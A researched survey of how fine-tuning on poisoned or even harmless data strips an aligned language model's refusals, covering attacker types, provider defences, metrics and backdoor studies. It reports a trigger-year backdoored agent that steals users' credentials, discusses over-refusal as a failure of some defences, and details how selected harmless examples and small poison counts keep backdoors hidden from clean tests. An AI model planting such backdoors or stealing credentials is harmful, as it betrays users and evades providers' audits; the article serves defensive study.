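# Poisoned examples in benign fine-tuning data and the defences against them

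## Fine-tuning an aligned model on data from others

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it a task such as sorting customer complaints or solving arithmetic problems. The model is normally already aligned, meaning that its developer has trained it to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Fine-tuning can undo the refusals by accident, even when the data contains nothing harmful, which researchers call benign drift. It can also undo them because someone has slipped harmful examples into otherwise harmless data, which is deliberate poisoning. A defence against benign drift may or may not work against deliberate poisoning, and whether it does depends a good deal on who supplies the data, who runs the training and who keeps the finished model.

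### Alignment, the training loss and adapters

A freshly pretrained model continues text and has no strong tendency to refuse anything until it is aligned. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) aligned their models on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts that look harmful because of a keyword or a touchy subject. They included the harmless prompts so that the model would not learn to refuse every prompt with an alarming word in it. Commercial developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes the model towards the kinds of answer that people rated highly.

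Alignment on paired examples and the customer's later training use the same procedure, supervised fine-tuning. Each example is a prompt *x* with a target answer *y*. The model handles text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training loss of one example is the negative log-probability of the target answer, which splits into a sum over the answer's *L* tokens:

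$$\ell_\theta(x, y) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{l-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and π for the probabilities they produce. A target token adds about 0.1 to the loss if its probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if its probability is 0.01. Training repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction to shift the weights that lowers the average loss, and takes a small step in that direction.

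The training formula has no term for what an answer is about. A typical poisoned example pairs a harmful request with a compliant answer. An aligned model gives that answer a low probability, so the example starts with a high loss, which training can reduce substantially. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to the update step, which adds up the gradients of harmful and harmless examples without distinguishing between them.

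Many of the experiments train an adapter instead of the whole model, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, and adds their product to the frozen matrix. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, this reduces the trainable numbers from about 16.8 million to 65,536. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* gives speed and lower cost as the benefits for customers. But freezing the original weights does not protect the model's refusals. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists an early attack, from 2023, that removed a model's alignment with LoRA alone.

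### How a fine-tuning service works

Most research on the subject assumes a commercial fine-tuning service. The provider aligns a model once. Customers then upload datasets, and for each one the provider trains a copy of the aligned model and hosts the result on its own servers. Customers can query the resulting model but never receive its weights.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide shows how little data and time fine-tuning takes. The minimum upload is ten examples, and OpenAI recommends starting with fifty. The guide's demonstration uses ten questions about the weather in American cities. The job passes over them ten times, and the service returns an identifier for the new model after about fifteen minutes. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027, although tuned models will keep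 running until their base models retire. Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) still promotes fine-tuning on its Foundry platform, and the software company Tessl reported after OpenAI's announcement that business customers could still tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

A provider can step in at four points along this pipeline:

1. Before any customer arrives, it can change the alignment training so that later fine-tuning does less damage.
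2. When a file comes in, it can screen the examples and remove some or reject the job.
3. During training, it can alter the loss, the weights open to change or the mix of data.
4. After training, it can test the model, then block it or try to repair it.

(It can also filter requests and answers once the model is running, but that defends the service and leaves the model as it is.)

Commercial services already run checks at two of these points. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check on the training data, which fails the job if it detects harmful content above a set severity. A second check, after training, simulates conversations with the tuned model and determines whether it can be deployed. Customers cannot adjust the thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, OpenAI also tests the finished model, scoring it in 13 safety categories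 and blocking it if too many test examples fail in any one of them.

A fifth idea is to realign the model after every fine-tuning job. Huang and colleagues argue that providers would not do this because alignment datasets are large, which makes the cost per customer too high, and because a second round of alignment may erase some of what the customer paid for. Repair methods are meant to provide the same benefit at a lower cost.

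Defence papers also assume that the provider has some data of its own. *Surgery* (2026) is typical in assuming two datasets, one that pairs harmful prompts with safe responses and one that pairs harmful prompts with harmful responses. Huang and colleagues insist that the provider's harmful examples differ from the attacker's, because a defender who already had the attack data would have no problem left to solve.

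### Three kinds of attacker

**The malicious customer** uploads a file intended to remove the model's refusals. This attacker chooses every example, may choose some training settings such as the number of passes, and queries the model afterwards, but cannot change the alignment stage or the hosting. The obvious motive is to get a capable model that answers what the public version refuses. Huang and colleagues suggest a stranger motive, which is to frame the provider, since it may be liable for harmful answers that come from its servers. The provider can still defend at all four points, but it cannot trust the customer's description of the data or a "clean" sample that the customer supplies. It also has to expect an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and chooses data or settings to get around it.

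**The poisoned contribution.** An honest customer can also upload a poisoned file. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, point out that organisations often gather instruction data from crowdworkers or open-source communities and have trouble vetting it, so a contributor can mix in malicious examples. The contributor controls only part of the file and usually cannot choose the training settings. All four points again stay open, and this time the customer is on the defender's side. The customer may know which examples came from which source, can drop a suspect batch, and can test the finished model on trusted data. Those tests can miss the poisoning if the contributor has planted a trigger, an input feature that switches on behaviour the model otherwise does not show.

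Huang and colleagues describe a version of this case with no attacker, in which a customer accidentally includes harmful examples while collecting data. They consider this more common than malice. The provider receives much the same file in either case, with harmful examples its owner does not know about, but nobody selected the accidental ones to get past a filter.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can download them and fine-tune the model privately. The developer can't screen the training data, constrain the training job or check the tuned model before it is deployed, so it can only build in defences at the alignment stage, before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists steering, model editing, pruning, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), distillation and merging as further ways to get round safeguards built into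 the weights, and judges that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range of methods.

The published numbers for this setting warrant some suspicion. Papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, outside testers have found that the best ones resist several hundred. Developers seldom publish tests of their own. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with a reported pre-release test of adversarial fine-tuning.

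Sources disagree about whether this setting is a fair test. Huang and colleagues doubt that a developer is responsible for a model that somebody else trained and deployed, and add that a user with full control can train for longer. The 2026 risk framework does hold developers responsible, and asks them to assess the likely range of modified versions before any release. Neither source expects present safeguards to hold.

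An honest company may download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on its own machines, using data that a stranger has poisoned. It then has the same problem as the honest customer above. Because it acts as both provider and customer, it can screen the data, constrain the training and test the result itself.

| Point of defence | Malicious customer | Poisoned contribution | Attacker with the weights |
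|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the model beforehand | Provider | Provider | Developer, before release |
| Filter the data | Provider | Provider and customer | Nobody |
| Constrain the training | Provider | Provider | Nobody |
| Audit or repair the result | Provider | Provider and customer | Nobody |

### Datasets and measures

A standard experiment mixes harmful examples into a harmless task dataset at some poison ratio *p* (the poisoned share of the examples), fine-tunes an aligned model on the mixture and tests what comes out. The same few datasets turn up again and again:

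- GSM8K: school-level maths word problems that take several steps and end in a checkable number.
- SST-2: single sentences from film reviews, which the model labels positive or negative.
- BeaverTails: harmful prompts with both safe and harmful answers, a common source of poison and of test questions.
- HEx-PHI: harmful prompts without answers, used for testing.

The attack data, the defender's own harmful examples and the test data often all come from one dataset, BeaverTails. The individual examples should differ, but a real attacker could use harmful data from elsewhere. Li and colleagues complain that hardly anyone has systematically tested alignment-stage defences against such data.

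Four measures matter for reading the results. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. The harmful score (HS) is the share of responses that a classifier judges harmful. Task accuracy is the share of test questions from the customer's own task that the model answers correctly. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the model refuses.

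Suppose a laboratory tests five models on 100 harmful requests, 100 maths problems and 100 harmless questions with alarming words in them ("how do I kill a background process?"). The percentages are invented:

| Model | ASR | HS | Task accuracy | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Answers everything | 100 | 95 | 60 | 0 |
| Refuses at any alarming word | 3 | 3 | 60 | 90 |
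| Produces gibberish | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Works as intended | 3 | 3 | 60 | 4 |

The model that refuses everything ranks best of the five on ASR alone. Task accuracy reveals its failure, but not that of the model that refuses prompts with alarming words, because maths problems rarely contain such words. The gibberish model has a perfect harmful score but an ASR of 100, assuming a crude test that counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

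Real results show the same trap. Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on GSM8K with 10% of the examples poisoned. Undefended fine-tuning, with no safety measure at all, gave an ASR of 76.7%. A defence called Lisa, which returns to safety examples throughout training, cut that to 1.8%, and another called Learning without Forgetting, which holds the model's internal representations close to those of the aligned original, cut it to 2.7%. Their task accuracies were almost equal, at 20.0% and 20.4%. But the model trained with Lisa refused 18.0% of harmless look-alike requests and the other only 3.0%. (Learning without Forgetting has troubles of its own at higher poison ratios.)

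The names of these measures are not fully settled. Huang and colleagues found that papers use different names for essentially the same property and measure it in different ways. Some count the answers that a moderation model flags, some use GPT-4 to grade harmfulness on a five-point scale, and some search for refusal phrases. Alssum and colleagues report an ASR but calculate it with a safety classifier, which makes it close to a harmful score.

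Figures from different papers are not directly comparable, even when the experiments sound alike. Nguyen and colleagues and Alssum and colleagues both aligned Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it without a defence on GSM8K, with a fifth of the examples drawn from harmful BeaverTails data. Nguyen's team reports a harmful score of 23.9%, while Alssum's reports an attack success rate of 83.3%. Nguyen's team used 1,000 examples and 20 passes, while Alssum's used 5,000 examples and 3 passes at a higher learning rate. The test prompts and judges also differed. A defence's score therefore means little without the undefended score from the same experiment.

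## How harmless data can weaken safety

To measure benign drift, experimenters send the same harmful requests to an aligned model before and after fine-tuning it on harmless data, and have the same judge grade both sets of answers:

$$\text{drift} = \mathrm{ASR}(\theta_{\text{after}}) - \mathrm{ASR}(\theta_{\text{before}})$$

A rise in unsafe behaviour counts as benign drift if every training example looks harmless, so that a person reading the request and the answer would object to neither, and if nobody chose the examples to make the model less safe.

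Real datasets meet the first condition only approximately. Many of the experiments below use Alpaca, a public collection of about 50,000 everyday instructions with answers. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harm classifier over examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, and it flagged 0.6% of them. Some of those flags may be false alarms. Careful experimenters remove suspicious examples by keyword before they start, which catches the obvious cases.

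### The 2023 experiments

Much of the later work starts from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two aligned models, GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial service and Llama-2-7B-Chat with its official training recipe. For testing, they collected 330 harmful requests, thirty for each of eleven uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. This test set is now known as HEx-PHI. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the team reported the share that received a 5. This measure is strict because vague or half-hearted answers do not count towards it.

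They ran separate experiments on ordinary instruction data and on small sets of openly harmful examples, with no mixing of the two:

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, one pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (a smaller instruction set), one pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| 10 harmful examples, five passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
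| 100 harmful examples, five passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

The starting values differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model, which affect how often it refuses.

The first two rows show benign drift, and the last two show an attack. The ten-example job on GPT-3.5 cost less than twenty cents, and the one on Llama-2 took five weight updates. Ten harmful examples did far more damage than tens of thousands of harmless ones. The comparison is a little unfair because the Llama-2 attack used a higher learning rate and smaller batches than the Alpaca run, but the gap is very large.

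Drift also varied by category. After fine-tuning on any of the harmless datasets, both models gave harmful answers more readily to requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than to requests in the other categories. Qi and colleagues suspected that gaps in the original alignment data were the cause, but they could not rule out a bias in the pretraining text.

It is unclear how large benign drift usually is. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that careless training settings cause most of it. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, the attack success rate (ASR) was 15.96%. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size and similar settings reduced it to 4.62% without a substantial drop in the model's instruction-following score. Another instruction dataset, ORCA, caused almost no drift, with an ASR of 0.0% after training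 on 15,000 examples and 0.19% after 50,000.

A year later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported a much worse result in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Updating all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 random Alpaca examples raised the ASR from 6.2% to 75.4%. With a LoRA adapter it ended at 2.4%, so the choice between full training and an adapter matters a great deal here. But full training can't be the only cause of the high ASR. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, also trained all the weights on 100 random Alpaca examples, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes, and got only 13.0%. They used the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, and their test requests and judge were different too.

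*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that experimenters usually run each condition only once, with one group of settings, because the computing is expensive. Drift itself does happen, in several model families and under several judges. (Alssum and colleagues also found it after harmless maths, sentiment and code data.)

### Safety as a forgotten task

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why harmless data can weaken safety. One was a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, so that training for the first weakens the second. The other was catastrophic forgetting, a long-known problem in which a neural network trained on one task and then on another gets worse at the first.

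Alssum and colleagues give the clearest version of the forgetting account. They treat alignment as task one and the customer's data as task two. During task two, training minimises only the loss on the customer's examples. That loss doesn't measure whether the model still refuses a request for malware, so if a change to the weights improves performance on those examples but also disrupts refusals, training will make it. On this view, any harmless data can do damage, because training on it changes the weights. Harmful examples add a second problem, because their target answers directly contradict what the model learned in task one.

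Earlier research gives a serious reason to doubt that harmless data can weaken safety. It suggests that a model's refusals depend on a small fraction of its weights, or on a small number of directions in which the weights can move. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model can move in 7 billion independent directions. If 1,000 of those matter for safety, a random update has on average about one seven-millionth of its squared length in them. Training on maths problems should therefore barely move the weights in those directions.

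In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) accept that the first fine-tuning updates may well leave a model's safety intact, but they prove that under certain conditions later updates will weaken it.

1. Near the aligned model, safety loss grows with the square of the distance moved in a sensitive direction. If *s* is that distance and λ the curvature (how sharply the loss bends upwards there), the damage is at least about ½λ*s*².
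2. The gradient for the new task may start with no component in the sensitive directions. But the gradient changes as the weights move, and if the tasks are coupled, a component appears and grows. The weights then accelerate sideways, much as a ball does on a tilting table, and after training time *t* the distance *s* is at least proportional to γ*t*², where γ measures the strength of the coupling.
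3. Putting the second result into the first gives damage of at least the order of

$$\lambda \gamma^2 t^4$$

Doubling the training time would then multiply this lower bound by sixteen, which would explain why safety can seem fine for a while and then fail suddenly. The theorem applies early in training, to an idealised process with infinitely small steps, and requires γ to be above zero. A dataset such as ORCA could have a γ close to zero, but none of these papers measured it.

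Some of the experiments fit this picture of weights drifting into sensitive regions. Kim and colleagues found that smaller and steadier updates preserved more refusals. In Guo's tests, the LoRA adapter that looked safe after 100 examples had an attack success rate of 44.8% after 5,000, so the drift may only have been slower.

"Forgetting" may be a misleading word for this effect, because Guo and colleagues found that the damaged models could mostly still recognise a harmful request. After the models had been trained on 100 harmless examples, the researchers gave them ten safety examples, and the ASR dropped to 0%. They also measured how far the model leaned towards refusal or compliance at each layer. In the damaged model, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up higher. They conclude that training disrupts the last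 stage of the computation, where recognition of a harmful request turns into a refusal, and leaves the recognition largely intact. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar view by analysing the shape of the loss, and describes safety behaviours as shifted to less influential regions of the weights rather than erased.

Guo and colleagues' layer-by-layer readings are more persuasive evidence that safety knowledge survives than two of their other tests. In one test, they forced each answer to begin with an apology, which cut the attack success rate of one damaged model from 59.6% to 2.1% and of another from 85.7% to 34.9%. But an answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal whether or not the model retains that knowledge. In the other, they copied the final layer's internal state from the aligned model into the damaged one, which restored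 96.9% of the preference for refusing. That layer feeds almost directly into the output, so a high figure was to be expected.

Guo and colleagues checked the ten-example recovery for side effects using general benchmarks that do not measure over-refusal, so the repaired models may simply refuse too much.

Training on more data causes something closer to real forgetting. After full training on 5,000 harmless examples, the Llama model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped from 68.6% to 28.0%, where guessing would give about 25%. Even then, fifty safety examples were enough to restore the refusals. The forgetting account seems right that changing the weights is enough to cause drift, but it is probably wrong about what the model loses, at least in short training jobs.

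Researchers have proposed several other mechanisms, which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorts into model-based and data-based explanations. The model-based ones include the ideas that alignment mainly affects the opening words of an answer, and that a fine-tuned model reverts towards what it learned in its much larger pretraining. The data-based ones concern the content of the examples, or how closely they resemble the data used for alignment. Kim and colleagues found that ORCA was the closest of their three datasets to a public safety dataset, but the similarity was tiny in all three cases, and they doubted that it could explain the difference by itself.

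### Learning to stop refusing

Wang and colleagues start from the harmless requests that an aligned model wrongly refuses. Suppose a help desk uploads a fine-tuning file in which someone asks how to kill a background process and gets a plain answer. If the model would have refused because of the word "kill", training on this example pushes it from refusing towards answering, just as training on an openly harmful example would.

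The effect on the model's other refusals depends on how it fits the example. It may learn something narrow, such as that questions about computer processes are fine, and still refuse requests for malware. Or it may become less likely to refuse requests in general. Wang and colleagues call the second outcome safety offset learning, and propose that it occurs only when the model initially refuses a large share of the training requests and no superficial cue lets it fit the data without changing its refusals more generally.

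They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine harmless training sets, using LoRA and 300 updates each time. For every set they recorded how often the model refused the training requests beforehand, and then its ASR on 520 harmful requests afterwards. These four results show the pattern:

| Initial refusal of the harmless requests | Superficial cue available | ASR after training |
|---|---|---|
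| 0.91 | No | 0.69 |
| 0.94 | Yes | 0.05 |
| 1.00 | Yes | 0.17 |
| 0.33 | No | 0.11 |

The first two sets provoked nearly the same amount of refusal, but one did about fourteen times as much damage as the other. Across all nine sets, initial refusal alone hardly predicted the damage (the rank correlation was 0.10, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order).

Each cell of this experiment comes from a single run with one random seed, which is less of a worry because the main contrast is large. He and colleagues ran each of their conditions five times, and the attack success rate in the noisiest condition had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The main contrast of 64 points is well outside that, but the difference between 0.11 and 0.17 could easily be luck. Wang and colleagues say they rely only on the large contrasts.

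A second experiment varied how often the model initially refused the training examples while keeping the answers the same. Before training, the model refused four versions of the same 100 harmless examples at rates of 6%, 18%, 49% and 88%. After training, the average harmfulness of its answers to harmful requests, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively, compared with 1.00 for the original examples. Harmfulness rose with the initial refusal rate, as the theory predicts, though this experiment also used a single seed.

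The ASR overstates how dangerous these models were, because here it counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success. After training on the full harmless dataset that Wang and colleagues later built, Llama-3.1-8B reached an ASR of 0.94 but an average harmfulness of only 2.82, compared with 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. It had largely stopped refusing, but many of its answers were still of little use to anyone with bad intentions.

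Under the theory, the damage is also caused by the direction of the change, from refusing to answering, but this remains unproven. Wang and colleagues tried to test it by training the model to refuse the same requests. The ASR fell to zero, as they had predicted, but in a separate test one resulting model refused every harmless request and the other refused 66.5%. Models that refuse so many requests would have passed the safety test whether or not the theory was true, and the researchers report the control as unresolved.

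Safety offset learning and the forgetting account explain different cases. Safety offset learning requires harmless requests that the model refuses, and ordinary datasets contain few of them. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary Alpaca data, safety hardly changed. The 100 random examples that severely weakened Llama-3.1's safety in Guo's experiment were presumably requests that the model would have answered anyway, so some disturbance of the weights better explains that result. Safety offset learning fits best where a customer's legitimate work involves subjects close to forbidden ones, as it might for a poison control centre or a computer security firm, though Wang and colleagues did not test such customers.

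### Harmless examples chosen to do damage

Qi and colleagues recognised in 2023 that if some harmless datasets weaken safety more than others, an attacker could search for the ones that weaken it most. Such a dataset meets the first condition for benign drift, since every example is harmless, but not the second.

He and colleagues showed how much room there is for this, although their aim was diagnosis. They wanted to find out which harmless examples were responsible for drift, so that people could debug their datasets. After screening Alpaca for harmful content, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on various groups of 100 examples:

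| 100 training examples | ASR after training |
|---|---|
| Harmless, selected as least damaging | 3.8% |
| Harmless, random | 13.0% |
| Openly harmful | 65.8% |
| Harmless, selected as most damaging | 71.0% |

The harmless examples at the bottom of the table did at least as much damage as the openly harmful ones. *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then studied the selection of harmless examples as a deliberate attack. Models trained on harmless examples selected from Alpaca and Dolly averaged 3.47 and 3.71 on the five-point scale. Random examples from the same datasets gave 1.13 and 1.21, and openly harmful examples gave 3.55. Content checks flagged few of the selected examples because they contained nothing harmful.

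Damaging examples also occur in data that nobody has deliberately poisoned. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) searched Tulu 3, a public training set of 939,343 examples, for those that push a model in the same direction as unsafe answers do. They found many that looked harmless, and models trained without them were harder to attack.

Nobody can tell benign drift from deliberate poisoning by reading the file alone. Two customers could upload the same 100 harmless examples in the same order, one having collected them for a tutoring app and the other having searched for them because they weaken refusals. With identical settings, the provider would end up with two identical models. The first case is drift and the second is poisoning only because the customers chose the examples for different reasons.

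| | Nobody chose the examples to weaken safety | Somebody chose them to weaken safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless content** | Benign drift | Deliberate poisoning that a content check can miss |
| **Harmful content** | Accidental contamination | Deliberate poisoning in its familiar form |

How much damage a harmless example does depends on the model and the training settings as well as on the example. The Alpaca examples that He and colleagues picked as most damaging, using Llama-2-7B-Chat, gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 57.0% on Llama-3-8B and 49.3% on Google's Gemma-7B, compared with 25.9% and 34.2% for random examples. When Wang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 100 examples selected in a similar way, average harmfulness reached only 1.59 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.04 on a small Qwen model, where 1 is the minimum. Conversely, Guo and colleagues picked harmless examples that should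 have done the least damage to Llama-3.1 and still got an ASR above 52%.

Selection makes an otherwise rare, extreme result likely. The 71.0% in He's experiment is almost seven standard deviations above the average for random draws. Five runs are too few to estimate a probability from that, but a customer who picks Alpaca examples at random should not expect to reach 71.0%.

Honest customers choose data on a particular subject, and some subjects weaken safety more than others. Fine-tuning on 100 random examples from the GSM8K maths problems gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.0%, while the model's accuracy on such problems rose from 18.4% to 21.0%. A provider therefore learns very little about a customer from noticing that their file is narrow or unusual. Better evidence would come from outside the file, such as where the examples came from, whether they suit the stated task, and whether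 the customer keeps submitting altered versions after a rejection.

Intent matters mainly because an attacker can adapt to the provider's defences. A tutoring company will upload much the same maths problems whatever the defences are, but an attacker can search again for harmless examples that still get through. A provider that tests its defence on random harmless data learns how well it handles typical customers, and should expect it to do worse on examples that an attacker has selected to get past it.

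## Deliberate poisoning and how much of it is needed

In its familiar form, deliberate poisoning means putting openly harmful examples into an otherwise ordinary dataset. If a file contains $N_b$ benign examples and $N_h$ harmful ones, its poison ratio is

$$p = \frac{N_h}{N_b + N_h}$$

A file of 980 customer-service conversations and 20 harmful requests with compliant answers has a *p* of 0.02. Fine-tuning lowers the average loss over the whole file, which combines the average loss on the benign examples, $L_b$, with that on the harmful ones, $L_h$:

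$$L(\theta) = (1-p)\,L_b(\theta) + p\,L_h(\theta)$$

A large model can usually lower its loss on the benign and harmful examples at once, because learning to handle refunds hardly interferes with learning to answer requests for malware. Harmful examples can remove refusals on their own, as Qi and colleagues' ten-example attack showed. But when the file also contains benign examples, the model learns the customer's task too, so it passes the test that most customers run.

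Accuracy on clean inputs therefore does not reveal a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that as the number of poisoned examples grew, the attack went from barely detectable to more than 90% successful, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed almost constant. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a reason, using a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. A small amount of poison shifts the classifier's margins on its two clean classes by equal and opposite amounts. The effects of these shifts on accuracy cancel, except for a remainder proportional to the square of the poison share, so halving the share reduces the effect to a quarter.

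Training loss is no better for detecting an attack. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained four models on the same poisoned mixture, changing only the random seed. The final losses were within 0.007 of each other, but the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

Published tests of defences cover a wide range of poison ratios. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports both harmful score and task accuracy at a *p* of 0.5, and *GradShield* (2026) goes up to 0.9. Even at 0.5, half the file is harmful, and anyone who opened it would notice within a few lines. Such tests put a defence under stress, but they model an attack by a careless malicious customer more closely than one by a contributor who hopes to stay hidden.

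### Harm on every request, and harm behind a trigger

Poisoning can change how a model answers harmful requests in general, or only how it answers requests that contain a trigger. A provider can detect a general change by sending the tuned model a few hundred harmful requests and counting the refusals. But a backdoored model may refuse all of them, because none contains the trigger.

A backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of *triggered* requests that produce the planted behaviour. Testers also need a second figure for requests without the trigger. Pallakonda's team worked with agents, models that run commands on a user's computer, and used the current year as the trigger. Once the trigger year arrived, the agent stole the user's credentials while doing the requested work. The smaller of their two poisoned models did this on 99.6% of triggered requests and 0.3% of the others.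 On ordinary requests, it chose the right command 88.0% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a model they trained without the poison.

Benign examples also teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Without enough of them, the backdoor fires on requests that don't contain the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues counted a backdoor as hidden if it fired on at most 2% of such requests. Of the successful backdoors, 31 of 36 stayed hidden when the poisoned examples did not outnumber the benign ones, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. Backdoors that aren't hidden are much easier to catch, since a tester can come across the behaviour without knowing the trigger.

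### How a small share can supply most of the push

An invented example shows why 2% of a file can matter so much. Suppose that each harmful example pushes the weights against refusal with a strength of 1, that each benign example pushes the same way with a strength of only 0.01, and that *p* is 0.02. The harmful examples then supply this fraction of the average push:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 1}{0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.02}{0.0298} \approx 0.67$$

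So 2% of the examples supply about two thirds of the push. With these strengths, the two parts would contribute equally if *p* were just under 1%.

In practice, examples vary in strength. Reddy and colleagues describe research that scores an example's strength by comparing its gradient with those of harmful answers and of refusals. Strength also changes during training. As the model learns to produce the harmful answers, the loss on them falls and they change the model less.

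Now keep the 20 harmful examples and raise the number of benign ones from 980 to 99,980. The poison ratio drops to 0.0002, and the harmful part of the average update shrinks a hundredfold. But one pass over the larger file also takes a hundred times as many updates. Added up over the whole pass, the 20 harmful examples push with a total strength of 20 in both cases. (The small benign pushes add up too, and the result is benign drift.)

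Whether that total survives depends on the benign examples trained on between the harmful ones. If they undo the changes the harmful examples make, adding more of them weakens the poison, so the share of harmful examples matters. Otherwise the changes accumulate, and what matters is the number of harmful examples. A trigger probably favours accumulation, because ordinary examples don't contain it and so do little to undo the behaviour it sets off.

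### Why a fixed dataset size cannot settle it

Most experiments on poison ratios keep the size of the dataset fixed and replace benign examples with harmful ones. GradShield's test, for instance, used 1,000 examples and raised the harmful share from 10% to 90%. That also raised the number of harmful examples from 100 to 900 and cut the benign ones from 900 to 100. If the model gets worse, any of these three changes could be responsible.

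The adapter study has the same difficulty. Its backdoor became reliable at 23 poisoned examples, or 4.2% of the data. A dataset ten times as large would still need 23 if the count is what matters, but about 230 if the percentage is. The threshold also depends on the model. It was 23 examples for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at most 15 for one with 7 billion.

To separate number from share, an experimenter has to change the size of the dataset as well:

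| Dataset | Poisoned examples | All examples | Poison ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| B | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| C | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |

A and B should produce similar models if the number of poisoned examples decides the outcome, while A and C should do so if their share of the dataset decides it. Even this design is flawed, because a larger dataset means more training updates unless the experimenter corrects for it.

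### A near-constant number in pretraining

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. Its main tests concern pretraining, where earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text. For a large model, even 0.1% of the text would be an enormous amount to plant.

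The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which changed the share of poison without changing the model size. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

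The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that stops refusals can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse. They measured perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable, and treated a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

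"Near-constant" allows for some variation. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, published charts with the results that show a final rise of about 240 for the smallest model and above 400 for the other three. With 500 documents, the four curves largely overlap.

Comparing the four model sizes doesn't isolate the effect of dilution, because model size and clean data grew together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out that effect. The runs with half and double the usual amount of text avoid this problem by keeping model size fixed. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents with half, normal and double the amount of text. However, clean text varied only fourfold in this comparison, much less than across the whole experiment.

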